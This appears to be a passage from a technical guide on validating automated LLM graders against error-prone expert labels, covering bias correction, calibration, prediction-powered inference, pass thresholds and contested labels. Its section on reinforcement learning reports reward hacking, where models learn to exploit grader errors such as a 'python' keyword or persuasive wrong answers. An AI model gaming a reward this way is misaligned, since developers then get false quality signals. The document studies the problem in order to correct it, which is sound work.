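When an expert's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the expert passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, so the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

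Uncertainty about the error rates widens the margin further. Suppose the developers estimate them from 100 separate adjudicated outputs, 60 good and 40 bad. The variance formula of Choi and colleagues then gives a margin of about 14 points for the expert in the example, up from about 10. The margin would be 10 points if the developers ignored the expert's 200 labels and used the pass rate among the 100 adjudicated outputs, so the correction is not worth making with so few adjudicated outputs. The uncorrected 62% would also usually be closer to the truth than the corrected figure, but the developers couldn't know this without knowing how nearly the expert's mistakes cancel out.

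Choi and colleagues found that the same problem limits the value of automated graders. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key, which made 56 pairs of a judge and a judged model. Only six pairs would require fewer human labels to estimate the judge's error rates than to check a random sample of answers directly, even if the judge's verdicts were free. On a second test with images, no pair would. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have taken about four times as many human labels as a direct check. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have looked nearly as accurate.

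*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. They estimated the margin of error by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates. However, none of the 164 pairs consisted of two human-written comments, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the error rates apply to such pairs.

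The formula also fails when a grader reports no problems. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge that caught roughly a fifth of known failure patterns reported a 0% failure rate for a batch of conversations with a transaction agent. If the judge raises no false alarms, the corrected rate is zero divided by its sensitivity, which is zero no matter how many failures the judge misses. To put an upper limit on the true rate, the developers need human labels showing that the judge can detect failures in such conversations.

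### Recovering the grader's own error rates

Developers can also recover the grader's true sensitivity and specificity from its disagreements with an imperfect expert. Let x be the number of good outputs that the grader passes and y the number of bad ones. If the errors are conditionally independent, the expert passes 90% of the x outputs and 20% of the y outputs, and fails the rest. The table of totals then gives two equations:

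0.9x + 0.2y = 521

0.1x + 0.8y = 89

The solution is x = 570 and y = 40. The Rogan-Gladen formula gave totals of 600 good and 400 bad outputs, so the grader's sensitivity is 570 / 600 = 95% and its false-pass rate is 40 / 400 = 10%. Both are correct. Choi and colleagues write the two equations in matrix form and invert the matrix. Like the Rogan-Gladen formula, the method requires the expert's sensitivity and specificity, but it also requires the expert and grader to be conditionally independent.

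It also needs many labels. If the trusted set had 200 outputs instead of 1,000, the margin of error for the false-pass rate would be about 13 percentage points either way, even if the developers knew the expert's error rates exactly. With perfect labels, the margin would be about half that.

Without this step, developers can badly misestimate pass rates when they reuse a grader on other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that error rates measured once can serve for several models if the grader behaves the same way on all of them. The grader in the example does behave the same way, but the rates measured against the expert (a sensitivity of 84.0% and a false-pass rate of 23.4%) are wrong. The last two columns of the next table show the grader's pass rate after correction with the Rogan-Gladen formula, one using the true error rates and the other using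 these measured ones.

| Outputs that are truly good | Grader passes | Estimate with true error rates | Estimate with error rates measured against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% | 30% | 20% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 90% | 104% |

For the model on which the developers measured the error rates, the estimate equals the expert's pass rate of 62%. For the other models, it matches neither the true pass rate nor the one the expert would have given. The 380 outputs that the expert failed included 60 good ones, which accounted for most of the grader's apparent false passes. If another model produced a different mix of good and bad outputs, the share of good ones among those the expert failed would also differ, so the measured error rates would no longer apply. As a result, the estimates exaggerate the differences between models by about 40%.

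### When the expert and the grader share errors

Both corrections become unreliable when the expert and the grader tend to miss the same problems, such as when both mistake the same persuasive outputs for good ones. In the example, the grader passes 40 bad outputs and the expert passes 80. If their errors are independent, we expect both to pass eight of the same bad outputs. The next table changes only this overlap and keeps the accuracy of both the same.

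| Bad outputs that both pass | Agreement | Estimated sensitivity (true value 95%) | Estimated false-pass rate (true value 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.2% | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| 30 | 85.6% | 100.2% | 2.1% |
| 40 | 87.6% | 102.6% | −1.4% |

An overlap of 20 makes the grader look almost twice as good at catching bad outputs as it is, and the result does not look suspicious. A larger overlap produces impossible values, which should alert the developers, although sampling error can also produce them in a small trusted set.

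The Rogan-Gladen correction of the expert's pass rate does not involve the grader, so it would still give 60% as long as the expert's error rates are right. But shared errors can distort the estimates of those rates. Suppose the overlap is 20 and the developers estimate the expert's error rates by having a perfect adjudicator review only the outputs on which the expert and the grader disagree. This review misses the outputs on which both are wrong, so the developers would estimate that the expert passes about 16% of bad outputs instead of 20%. The corrected pass rate would then be 61.7%, hardly better than the original 62%.

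There is little evidence on how often conditional independence holds between a grader and the experts who check it. Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) report a related failure in *The RAT*, where an automated judge assessed both the retrieval and the answers of systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. Preliminary analyses did not support treating the two verdicts as independent, so the team used a more complex model that allows them to be related but still treats the human labels as correct.

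### Calibrating a grader's stated confidence

Some graders return a probability that an output is good instead of a pass or fail. The usual measure of how well these probabilities are calibrated is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, developers sort the outputs into bins by the probability the grader returned. For each bin, they find the gap between the average probability and the share of outputs that are actually good. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

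Errors in the labels make a well-calibrated grader look miscalibrated. Suppose that an expert passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and that a grader gives each output either a 90% or a 10% chance of being good, with both probabilities accurate. The expert passes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of the outputs in the first bin and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% in the second, so the grader seems overconfident in both, by 7 and 17 points. If 60% of all outputs are good, its measured expected calibration error (ECE) is about 11 points, although its true ECE is zero. Recalibrating it to state 83% and 27% would lower the measured ECE to zero and raise the true ECE to about 11 points.

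Hanada and Futami developed an estimator that corrects for this. It replaces each label A, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with

(A − false-pass rate) / (sensitivity − false-pass rate)

where both rates are the expert's. A pass in the example becomes (1 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1.14 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.2) / 0.7 = −0.29. These values make no sense for a single output, but their average over the 90% bin is 0.83 × 1.14 − 0.17 × 0.29 = 0.90, which is the true share of good outputs. The ECE calculation then proceeds as usual. With several experts, the estimator averages their corrected labels.

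Hanada and Futami tested recalibration on four tabular datasets, such as records of income and credit defaults. They trained ordinary classifiers on the original labels, simulated two to four annotators who made random mistakes, and recalibrated the classifiers using only those annotators' labels. The recalibration replaced each predicted probability with the average label of the examples in the same bin. The table gives the true ECE in percentage points.

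| Data | Before recalibration | Recalibrated on raw labels | Recalibrated on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Recalibrating on raw labels made three of the four worse and left the fourth about the same. Recalibrating on corrected labels helped in every case in this table, but temperature scaling, which adjusts all probabilities with a single number, made the MEPS predictions worse even with corrected labels. The simulated annotators made exactly the kind of error that the method assumes, so results with real experts would probably be less impressive.

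A second test used photographs that three people had each classified, with all the labels reduced to "animal" or "vehicle". Measured against the average of the human labels, recalibrating an image model on those labels lowered its ECE from 2.8 to 0.45 points, while recalibrating it on corrected labels raised the ECE to 4.3. But measured against the dataset's original labels, which served as the truth, recalibrating on the human labels had made calibration worse and recalibrating on the corrected labels had improved it. A developer with only the averaged labels would have chosen the wrong version. The noise-corrected estimator correctly identified the better version without using the original labels. This is only one image task with untrained labellers, but the labelling errors were real, and the method worked even though its assumptions, including error rates that do not vary with the model's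 score, may well not have held.

The estimator also needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 8,000 examples and a perfectly calibrated predictor, its estimate of the ECE was off by 1.3 to 2.0 points on average. Random gaps in individual bins count as miscalibration whether they are positive or negative, so they do not cancel. A trusted set of a few hundred items would give a much rougher estimate, and dividing by Youden's J would make it even rougher.

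### Combining a few expert labels with many grader scores

Several statistical methods combine a small number of expert labels with a large number of cheap grader scores. The best known is prediction-powered inference (PPI). In its simplest form, it starts from the grader's pass rate on a large collection of outputs and adds the average difference between the expert and the grader on the trusted set:

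estimate = grader's pass rate + (expert's pass rate − grader's pass rate on the trusted set)

In the example, the grader passes 61% of outputs and the expert 62%, so the estimate is 61 + (62 − 61) = 62%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased. However, it is an unbiased estimate of the average human label, not of the true pass rate. The correction compares the grader with the expert but not the expert with the truth, so the estimate keeps the expert's full two-point bias.

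More labels make this worse in one respect, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. With 2,000 expert labels and practically unlimited grader scores, the 95% interval would be about 62% ± 1.7 points and would exclude the true value, 60%, almost two-thirds of the time.

Expert errors also reduce the number of labels that PPI saves, because they lower the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the labels. The correlation is 0.60 in the example but would be 0.85 if the labels were perfect. With unlimited grader scores and the best weighting, PPI makes 200 expert labels as informative as about 310 used alone, compared with about 740 if the labels were perfect. In very small trusted sets, using the grader can even make the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that PPI++, a version that chooses how much weight to give the grader,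 does worse than the gold labels alone if the correlation is too low. For normally distributed scores, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels, or about 0.14 for 50 labels.

Hardy's study of classroom ratings suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal when human labels are this unreliable. He estimated that adding GPT models' ratings to the human ratings would have made the ratings worse. But on some tasks, smaller models trained for the purpose could have cut the cost of human rating by 80% and reduced bias.

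Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a way to remove the inherited bias. They start from a method related to PPI that also treats the human labels as correct, and they note that taking a majority vote among the human labels would not solve the problem. Instead they add a second correction of the same kind:

1. An automated classifier scores every item.
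2. Human coders label a random sample of the items.
3. An adjudicator labels a random subset of that sample.

The adjudicated items show how far off the coders' labels are on average, and the coders' labels, once corrected, show how far off the classifier is. In the example, the adjudicator's pass rate would be two percentage points lower than the expert's, so the estimate would become 61 + (62 − 61) + (60 − 62) = 60%.

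Unlike matrix inversion, this method works even if the coders share errors with one another or with the classifier, because the adjudicator's verdicts measure the bias directly. Developers can send disputed items to the adjudicator more often, as long as items the coders agree on also have a known chance of selection. In simulations where the coders' labels contained useful information, including them reduced the typical error by a modest 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. Chew and Williams state that the method recovers what the adjudication procedure would have concluded about every item. If the adjudicator has a mistaken belief, the estimate will reflect it.

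### Choosing a pass threshold

Developers who use a grader with a numerical score must choose the score an output needs to pass. A simple method is to set the threshold so that the grader passes as many outputs as the expert, but this copies any error in the expert's pass rate. On the weak model, where 30% of outputs are good but the expert passes 41%, even a grader that ranks every good output above every bad one would pass 110 bad outputs per 1,000, more than a quarter of everything it passes. On the strong model, where 90% are good but the expert passes only 83%, the same grader would reject 70 good outputs per 1,000. Matching the corrected pass rate instead would avoid both problems.

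Choosing the threshold that maximizes agreement with the expert also introduces bias. If an output has probability q of being good, the expert in the example passes it with probability 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), which exceeds 50% once q is above 43%. A grader with well-calibrated probabilities would therefore agree with the expert most often if it passed everything above 43%, but it would be right most often with a threshold of 50%. If the expert instead passes 95% of good outputs and catches only 60% of bad ones, the threshold with the highest agreement falls to 18%.

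A third approach limits the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied this for models that answer questions about medical images. When they picked the lowest threshold that kept errors within 20% on the labelled questions, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 cases. When they chose thresholds with a statistical safety margin, it exceeded 20% in one of 20 cases. The margin accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for wrong labels, and they state that their guarantee is relative to the correctness labels they used.

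How wrong labels affect such a guarantee depends on which mistakes the expert makes. In the running example, 40 of the 610 outputs that the grader passes are bad, an error rate of 6.6%, but the expert fails 89 of the 610, or 14.6%. Since this expert wrongly fails 10% of good outputs, the apparent error rate would stay near 10% even if the grader passed only good ones, so the developers could never confirm a limit of 5%. A lenient expert is more dangerous because the error rate then looks lower than it is. If the expert never fails a good output but misses half of the bad ones that the grader passes, an apparent error rate of 20% means that the true rate is 40%.

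### Training a model on the grader's verdicts

Errors in gold labels matter most when developers use the grader to train a model by reinforcement learning, because training changes the model's behaviour to raise its scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that noise in human annotations turns directly into noise in the reward.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training with imperfect graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. Errors do much more harm when the model can learn to trigger them. In another study, a grader that wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

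The errors that experts miss are often of the second kind, because they depend on how an answer is written. Suppose the experts from the earlier example, who pass 60% of persuasive wrong answers and 10% of plain ones, also pass 90% of right answers. A grader that imitates them gives an average reward of 0.1 for a plain wrong answer, 0.6 for a persuasive one and 0.9 for a right answer. On a question the model can't answer, making the wrong answer persuasive raises the reward by 0.5. Replacing a persuasive wrong answer with a right one adds only 0.3. Wen and colleagues saw the result of such incentives in models trained on predicted human approval.

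In a medical study covered by Gupta and Joshi, a weak automated judge decided whether a model's answers met the criteria in a marking scheme. Of the criteria for which the model newly earned credit, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. A stronger judge showed no such trend. However, the study measured these errors against a panel of leading language models, not physicians, so it would have missed mistakes that the panel shared with the judge.

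Some researchers try to correct the reward itself. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The first applies the Rogan-Gladen idea to each reward:

corrected reward = (reward − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

With the example grader's true error rates, a pass is worth 0.9 / 0.85 = 1.06 and a fail is worth −0.1 / 0.85 = −0.12. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. Like the Rogan-Gladen formula, this correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The second method needs only the false-fail rate, f. It weights the training update by f for each passed answer and by f − 1 for each failed one, so right answers have an average weight of zero and wrong ones a negative average weight. Cai and colleagues estimate f during training by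 sending a random sample of the rejected answers to a second, small language model. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) similarly corrects the rewards from a judge that looks at screens to decide whether an agent has completed its task.

These corrections give every passed answer the same value, so they cannot distinguish a persuasive wrong answer from a right one. They work on average if the grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders. But when the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give, the second method failed even with the true error rates. Only rechecking the labels worked when the key was wrong.

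Measured agreement is also a poor guide to whether a grader is good enough for training. In one study in the review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. These cut-offs may not hold elsewhere, but the grader in the running example has a true accuracy of 93%, which would put it in the helpful group, while its 81.2% agreement with the expert would put it just above the harmful group. A copy of the expert would have perfect agreement, but its true accuracy would fall between the two groups, where the study gives no clear answer.

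Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the grader's false-pass and false-fail rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. If experts supply the labels for this check, it can miss the errors that training has rewarded, so an adjudicator should also review a random sample of the outputs from late in training that both the grader and the expert passed.

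## Calibrating a grader when experts have no single right answer

Correcting for expert errors only makes sense if there is a right answer. A contested item has none, so developers must first decide what the grader should match. Suppose ten physicians judge the chatbot answer that sent a user with chest pain to an emergency department without giving the number 119. Six say it meets the criterion and four say it doesn't. If all ten would stand by their verdicts after reviewing the answer again and discussing it, developers can't calculate an error rate from this split.

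### Choosing a target

Most developers use the majority verdict as the gold label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, describe the standard procedure as collecting several human ratings per item, combining them into one gold label and measuring how often the grader matches it. Majority voting works well against careless slips, but on a contested item the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. If 60% of all qualified physicians would pass an answer, a random panel of three will fail it 35% of the time, and even a panel of eleven will fail it 25% of the time. The majority label is also the same whether the vote was 6–4 or unanimous.

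The grader could instead predict the full distribution of verdicts, here 60% "met" and 40% "not met". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, a preprint of the same paper, connects this idea with a "perspectivist turn" in language research, whose supporters treat disagreement as information to keep. The main drawback is that this approach needs many labels. With ten physicians, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and with a hundred it is still about 10. The distribution also mixes the physicians' slips and mistaken beliefs with their defensible views.

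A written guideline keeps the target the same when the panel changes and lets anyone check a label against the text. Goldfarb and colleagues, for example, have their experts apply shared editorial standards to news sources. But guidelines go out of date and don't cover every case, and experts who apply the same text can still disagree, as the lawyers in *AIReg-Bench* did.

In AI Evals FAQ's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), the machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", who can ask colleagues for input but has the final say on quality. This could be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. Husain argues that having one decision-maker prevents conflicting labels and endless debate. He adds that large organisations, and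 those that work across several domains or cultures, may need several annotators and should then measure their agreement.

A grader calibrated to one expert will learn that expert's mistaken beliefs as well as their standards, and developers will have no other expert's labels to help them find the mistakes. The expert may also be inconsistent, but developers can check this with little effort by having the expert relabel a few dozen items some weeks later without seeing the first labels.

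Developers can also leave contested items out of the score, or flag them and report them separately, as Zhai and colleagues did with the uncertain questions in *HLE-Verified*. Leaving them out makes the score easier to interpret but narrows what it covers. If a fifth of a chatbot's answers are contested, a grader that agrees with experts on 95% of the rest has been tested on only four fifths of the answers it will have to pass or fail in use.

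Contested items are also hard to identify. Two experts will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) on an item that splits experts 60/40, so more than half of such items look settled after two labels. But two experts who are independently right 85% of the time will disagree on about a quarter of the items that do have a right answer. A rule that drops every item on which two experts disagree would remove many items that have a right answer and keep many contested ones.

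The best target depends on what the developers want to claim. A company that wants its product to meet its own standards can reasonably let one expert set them. That expert's labels cannot support a claim that physicians in general would approve of the product's answers. That claim requires labels from a broad sample of physicians, and preferably the distribution of their verdicts. If the claim is that the answers comply with a guideline, the guideline is the natural target, even if some physicians disagree with it.

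### How a 60/40 split is scored

Suppose the grader returns a probability that an answer passes, and developers score the grader by squared error, the squared difference between this probability and the label. If 60% of the physicians pass an answer, the majority label is 1 (pass), while a soft label, which records the distribution of expert verdicts, is 0.6.

| Probability of a pass that the grader returns | Squared error against the majority label | Squared error against the soft label |
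|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.36 |

When six in ten physicians would give a pass and four in ten would object, a grader scores best against the majority label by predicting a pass with certainty, but scores best against the soft label by predicting a 60% probability of a pass.

The choice between majority labels and soft labels can also affect comparisons between models. Suppose 60% of physicians would pass each answer from one model, and 95% would pass each answer from another. Both models get a perfect score with majority labels from a large panel, but they score 60% and 95% with soft labels.

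Soft labels only help in this way if the grader can return a probability. A grader limited to "pass" or "fail" should still follow the majority. On items that 60% of physicians pass, its squared error is 0.16 if it always passes them and 0.36 if it always fails them. If it passed them at random 60% of the time, it would reproduce the physicians' distribution but agree with a given physician on only 52% of items, compared with 60% if it always passed them.

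Rewarding accurate probabilities doesn't require a large panel for every item. If one randomly chosen physician labels each item, the expected squared error for a 60/40 item is 0.24 plus the squared error against the soft label. The 0.24 is the same for every grader, so over enough items the graders will rank in the same order as they would against soft labels. Developers need several verdicts per item only if they want to know which items are contested.

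Soft labels mislead when the disagreement comes from errors. In an earlier example, experts passed 60% of persuasive wrong answers. The soft label for such an answer is 0.6, even though the answer is wrong. A grader that detects the mistake and returns 0 gets a squared error of 0.36, while one that predicts how often experts will be fooled gets an error of 0. Developers need to separate errors from real differences of opinion before they use the distribution of expert labels as a target.

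### Asking for every reasonable answer

Guerdan and colleagues model this separation and also consider a source of disagreement within a single rater. A physician may think that both "met" and "not met" are reasonable for the answer without the number 119, but the form accepts only one. Guerdan and colleagues call this a forced choice. The alternative is to ask raters to mark every option they consider reasonable, which gives a response set. With two options, the possible response sets are only "met", only "not met", or both.

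Guerdan and colleagues describe how a rater's opinion becomes a recorded label in three steps:

1. The rater has a stable response set, which contains the options they would consistently accept if they worked carefully.
2. Lapses of attention may change it, so the rater reports a different set. A table of probabilities, E, gives the chance of each change.
3. If the form allows only one answer, the rater picks one option from the set. A second table, F, gives the chance of each pick.

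If θ is the distribution of stable response sets among raters, the distribution of recorded answers is

O = F(Eθ)

Suppose 40% of physicians accept only "met", 30% accept only "not met" and 30% accept both. If nobody makes a mistake and everyone who accepts both reports "not met" out of caution, the recorded answers are 40% "met" and 60% "not met". Now suppose one in eight of the physicians who accept only "met" overlooks the sentence about the emergency department and reports "not met". The recorded answers become 35% "met" and 65% "not met", although no physician's considered opinion has changed.

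We cannot work out from the recorded answers alone how many physicians consider each answer reasonable. A 40/60 split could come from the physicians just described, 70% of whom accept "met" as reasonable. It could also come from a group in which 40% accept only "met" and 60% accept only "not met". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, forced choices determine the response sets (the answers each rater considers reasonable) only if the task is fully specified, meaning there are no more possible response sets than options.

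This model defines error as a departure from what a rater would consistently say when working carefully, so it would count an expert's mistaken belief as a real difference in interpretation. For example, a physician who relies on an outdated guideline would consistently give the wrong answer even when working carefully. Response sets can help separate indecision from firm disagreement, but finding mistaken beliefs still takes evidence and adjudication.

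### How a forced choice can favour the wrong grader

A grader that rates two answers as reasonable also has to choose one, and its choices may differ from the experts'. In the next table, the physicians are the error-free group from the example. Developers can estimate the same percentages for a grader by running it on the item many times, both with a forced choice and with a request for every reasonable answer.

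| | Accepts only "met" | Accepts only "not met" | Accepts both | Chooses "met" when forced | Accepts "met" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Grader A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Grader B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Grader A interprets the answer exactly as the physicians do but chooses "met" when it finds both "met" and "not met" acceptable. Grader B never finds both acceptable. When forced to choose, grader B matches the physicians perfectly, while grader A's most common verdict is the opposite of theirs. Comparing soft labels built from forced choices would also rank grader B higher, because it matches the physicians' distribution of forced choices too.

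Suppose the developers want to pass any answer that at least half of physicians would accept as meeting the criterion. The physicians' response sets imply a pass, and so do grader A's, but grader B would fail the answer. If the developers had relied on the forced choices, they would have picked grader B, which is the wrong grader for this purpose.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models as graders. The tasks included judging whether an online comment was toxic, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a summary was fluent or factually consistent. They selected graders by various measures of agreement, then compared how well those graders decided which outputs to block and estimated what share of outputs had a given property. Graders selected with standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than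 those selected with response sets. The figure was 34% in the preprint's first version, but that was based on only toxicity ratings and five models.

A later version of the preprint, which tests eight models, shows how such a loss can arise. For the fluency of summaries, comparing forced-choice distributions favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. The models handled borderline summaries very differently. When a model chose "not fluent", the chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

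The 31% is a worst case and depends partly on an assumption about human raters. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They assumed a probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, and tried values in the range they had measured for the models. If real raters were rarely undecided, or resolved their doubts as the models do, the loss could be smaller. In the fluency example, though, the simulated raters never accepted both options, so the models' behaviour alone was enough to cause the problem.

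None of the 11 tasks involved medicine, law or engineering, and the toxicity sample deliberately concentrated on comments with low agreement. Experts also face forms with too few options, so the mechanism should apply to them, but the loss may be larger or smaller. Experts may accept two answers less often than people who rate fluency if they apply precise criteria, and more often if they judge the quality of professional work. A developer could measure this by asking experts for both a forced choice and a response set on a sample of the trusted set. In the experiments, 200 or fewer such pairs were enough to recover most of the benefit of full response sets.

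Guerdan and colleagues also simulated rater error and found that it disturbed the ranking of graders less than forced choices did. This finding may not hold when graders and raters share errors, because the simulated graders departed from human opinion at random, in ways unrelated to the raters' mistakes. The accompanying proof shows that rankings can reverse when the two are related, as when an expert and a grader are both misled by the same persuasive answer.

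Response sets suit pass/fail criteria better than long scales. A pass/fail criterion has only three possible response sets, but a five-point scale has 31, far too many to estimate from a handful of ratings per item. For this reason, Guerdan and colleagues reduced the summaries' five-point scale to two categories. Their method does not cover continuous scores.

### When a grader agrees as well as the experts do

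Many developers accept a grader once it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. Au and Noronha use this standard to defend the automated grader that judged whether chatbots had held their position. On 30 items, their two human annotators had a kappa of 0.395 with each other, and the grader's kappa with the annotators was between 0.405 and 0.469. They conclude that the main problem was ambiguity near the boundary between categories, not a systematic failure of the grader. That may be right, but with 30 items the 95% margin of error for a kappa of 0.395 is roughly ±0.33, so the grader could easily be better or worse than a second annotator.

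The argument works best when items have right answers and everyone's errors are independent. Suppose each expert is right on 85% of yes/no items. Two experts will then agree on 74.5% of the items. A grader with accuracy a will agree with an expert on 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a) of the items, which equals 74.5% only when a is 85%, so a grader that matches the experts' agreement also matches their accuracy. A perfect grader would agree with each expert 85% of the time, so the experts' agreement with each other is not an upper limit.

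A fair comparison should hold the grader and the human to the same reference. Comparing both with a majority vote favours the human, who helped to decide the vote. Leave-one-out methods avoid this. In the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, at least three people label the items, and the developers then do the following:

1. Set aside one expert's labels.
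2. On each item, check whether the grader or this expert comes closer to the remaining experts' labels, counting a tie in favour of both.
3. Test whether the grader does at least as well as the expert overall, within an allowance chosen in advance to reflect that a grader is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and accept the grader if it succeeds against at least half of them.

This test is better than comparing two averages because it accounts for chance and shows whether one unusual expert is responsible for the result. But the remaining experts still serve as the reference, so it measures whether the grader could replace an expert without increasing disagreement, not whether the grader or the expert is right.

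Shared errors can make the test prefer a less accurate grader. In the earlier example, three experts are each right on 85% of items, with all three wrong together on 10% and independent errors on the rest. Suppose one grader gives the same wrong answers as the experts on that 10%, and another gets those items right. On the other items, both graders are as accurate as the experts and err independently of them.

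| | True accuracy | Agreement with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 85% | 90.6% |
| Grader that repeats the shared errors | 85% | 90.6% |
| Grader that avoids them | 95% | 80.6% |

The better grader appears to fall well short of the experts. It would pass the leave-one-out test only with an allowance of more than 10 percentage points, which would also let through graders that really are worse than an expert.

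Average agreement can also conceal rare but serious mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers recommend a dangerous dose. Two experts each independently catch 90% of these and agree with each other on 80% of the other 980, so they agree on 80% overall. A grader that passes all 20 dangerous answers but agrees with each expert on 82% of the others would agree with each expert on 80.6% overall, which is more than the experts agree with each other. Developers therefore need a separate test for such mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that a grader misses fewer than 5% of dangerous answers, they would have to test it on about 60 of them, and it would have to catch every one.

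When experts agree little, a grader can also match their level of agreement very easily. In the HealthBench data, pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time, and 77% of all verdicts were "met". A grader that always answered "met" would therefore agree with a physician on 77% of cases, only one percentage point below the physicians' agreement with each other. Correcting for chance reveals the difference, because the grader's kappa would be 0, whereas the physicians' alpha was about 0.38. But that correction does not help when the experts themselves barely agree beyond chance, as happened with Cecil and Freedman's two adjudicators.

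Even a grader that is interchangeable with one expert can distort a model's score, because developers apply it to every output. If many physicians each grade a few answers that omit the number 119, about 60% of these answers will pass. A grader that always applies the majority view will pass all of them, and one that always applies the minority view will fail all of them. A competent physician could hold either view, but a model that often gives this kind of answer will get very different scores from the two graders. Developers who use a grader to score models should compare its pass rate on each common type of contested answer with the whole panel's rate, and also measure its agreement with individual experts.

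### Repairing items before modelling disagreement

Much of this effort may be unnecessary if the disagreement comes from a badly designed task. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks from vague ones. A task is ambiguous if the instruction lacks the context needed to tell what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Developers can fix ambiguity by adding context and vagueness by defining the concept. Using a soft label instead would preserve the flaw and train the grader to predict how people respond to poor instructions.

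The HealthBench data offer some support for repairing the task first, since physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context. Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying the task fully wherever possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and instructing raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In their simulations, choosing a grader with one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as using three ratings per item on an underspecified one. Husain similarly suspects that if a team feels it needs five experts to judge a single interaction, its product's scope is too broad.

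However, Guerdan and colleagues doubt that developers can remove all indeterminacy from properties such as helpfulness or relevance. A "maybe" option records the physicians' doubts more faithfully, but the developers still have to decide whether "maybe" counts as a pass. Some repairs settle a dispute only by choosing a side. If the developers add a rule that sending the user to an emergency department is as good as giving the number 119, all ten physicians can apply it and agree, even though the four who considered the number essential may still think the answer is unsafe.

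Such a rule can still be useful if the developers publish it, because users can then see which standard the grader applies and object to it. To find out whether a repair clarified the question or merely imposed an answer, developers could give the revised item to new physicians and ask them to apply the rule and say whether they agree with it. If the physicians apply it consistently but still split 60/40 on whether it is a good rule, the grader has a clear target but the medical question remains contested.
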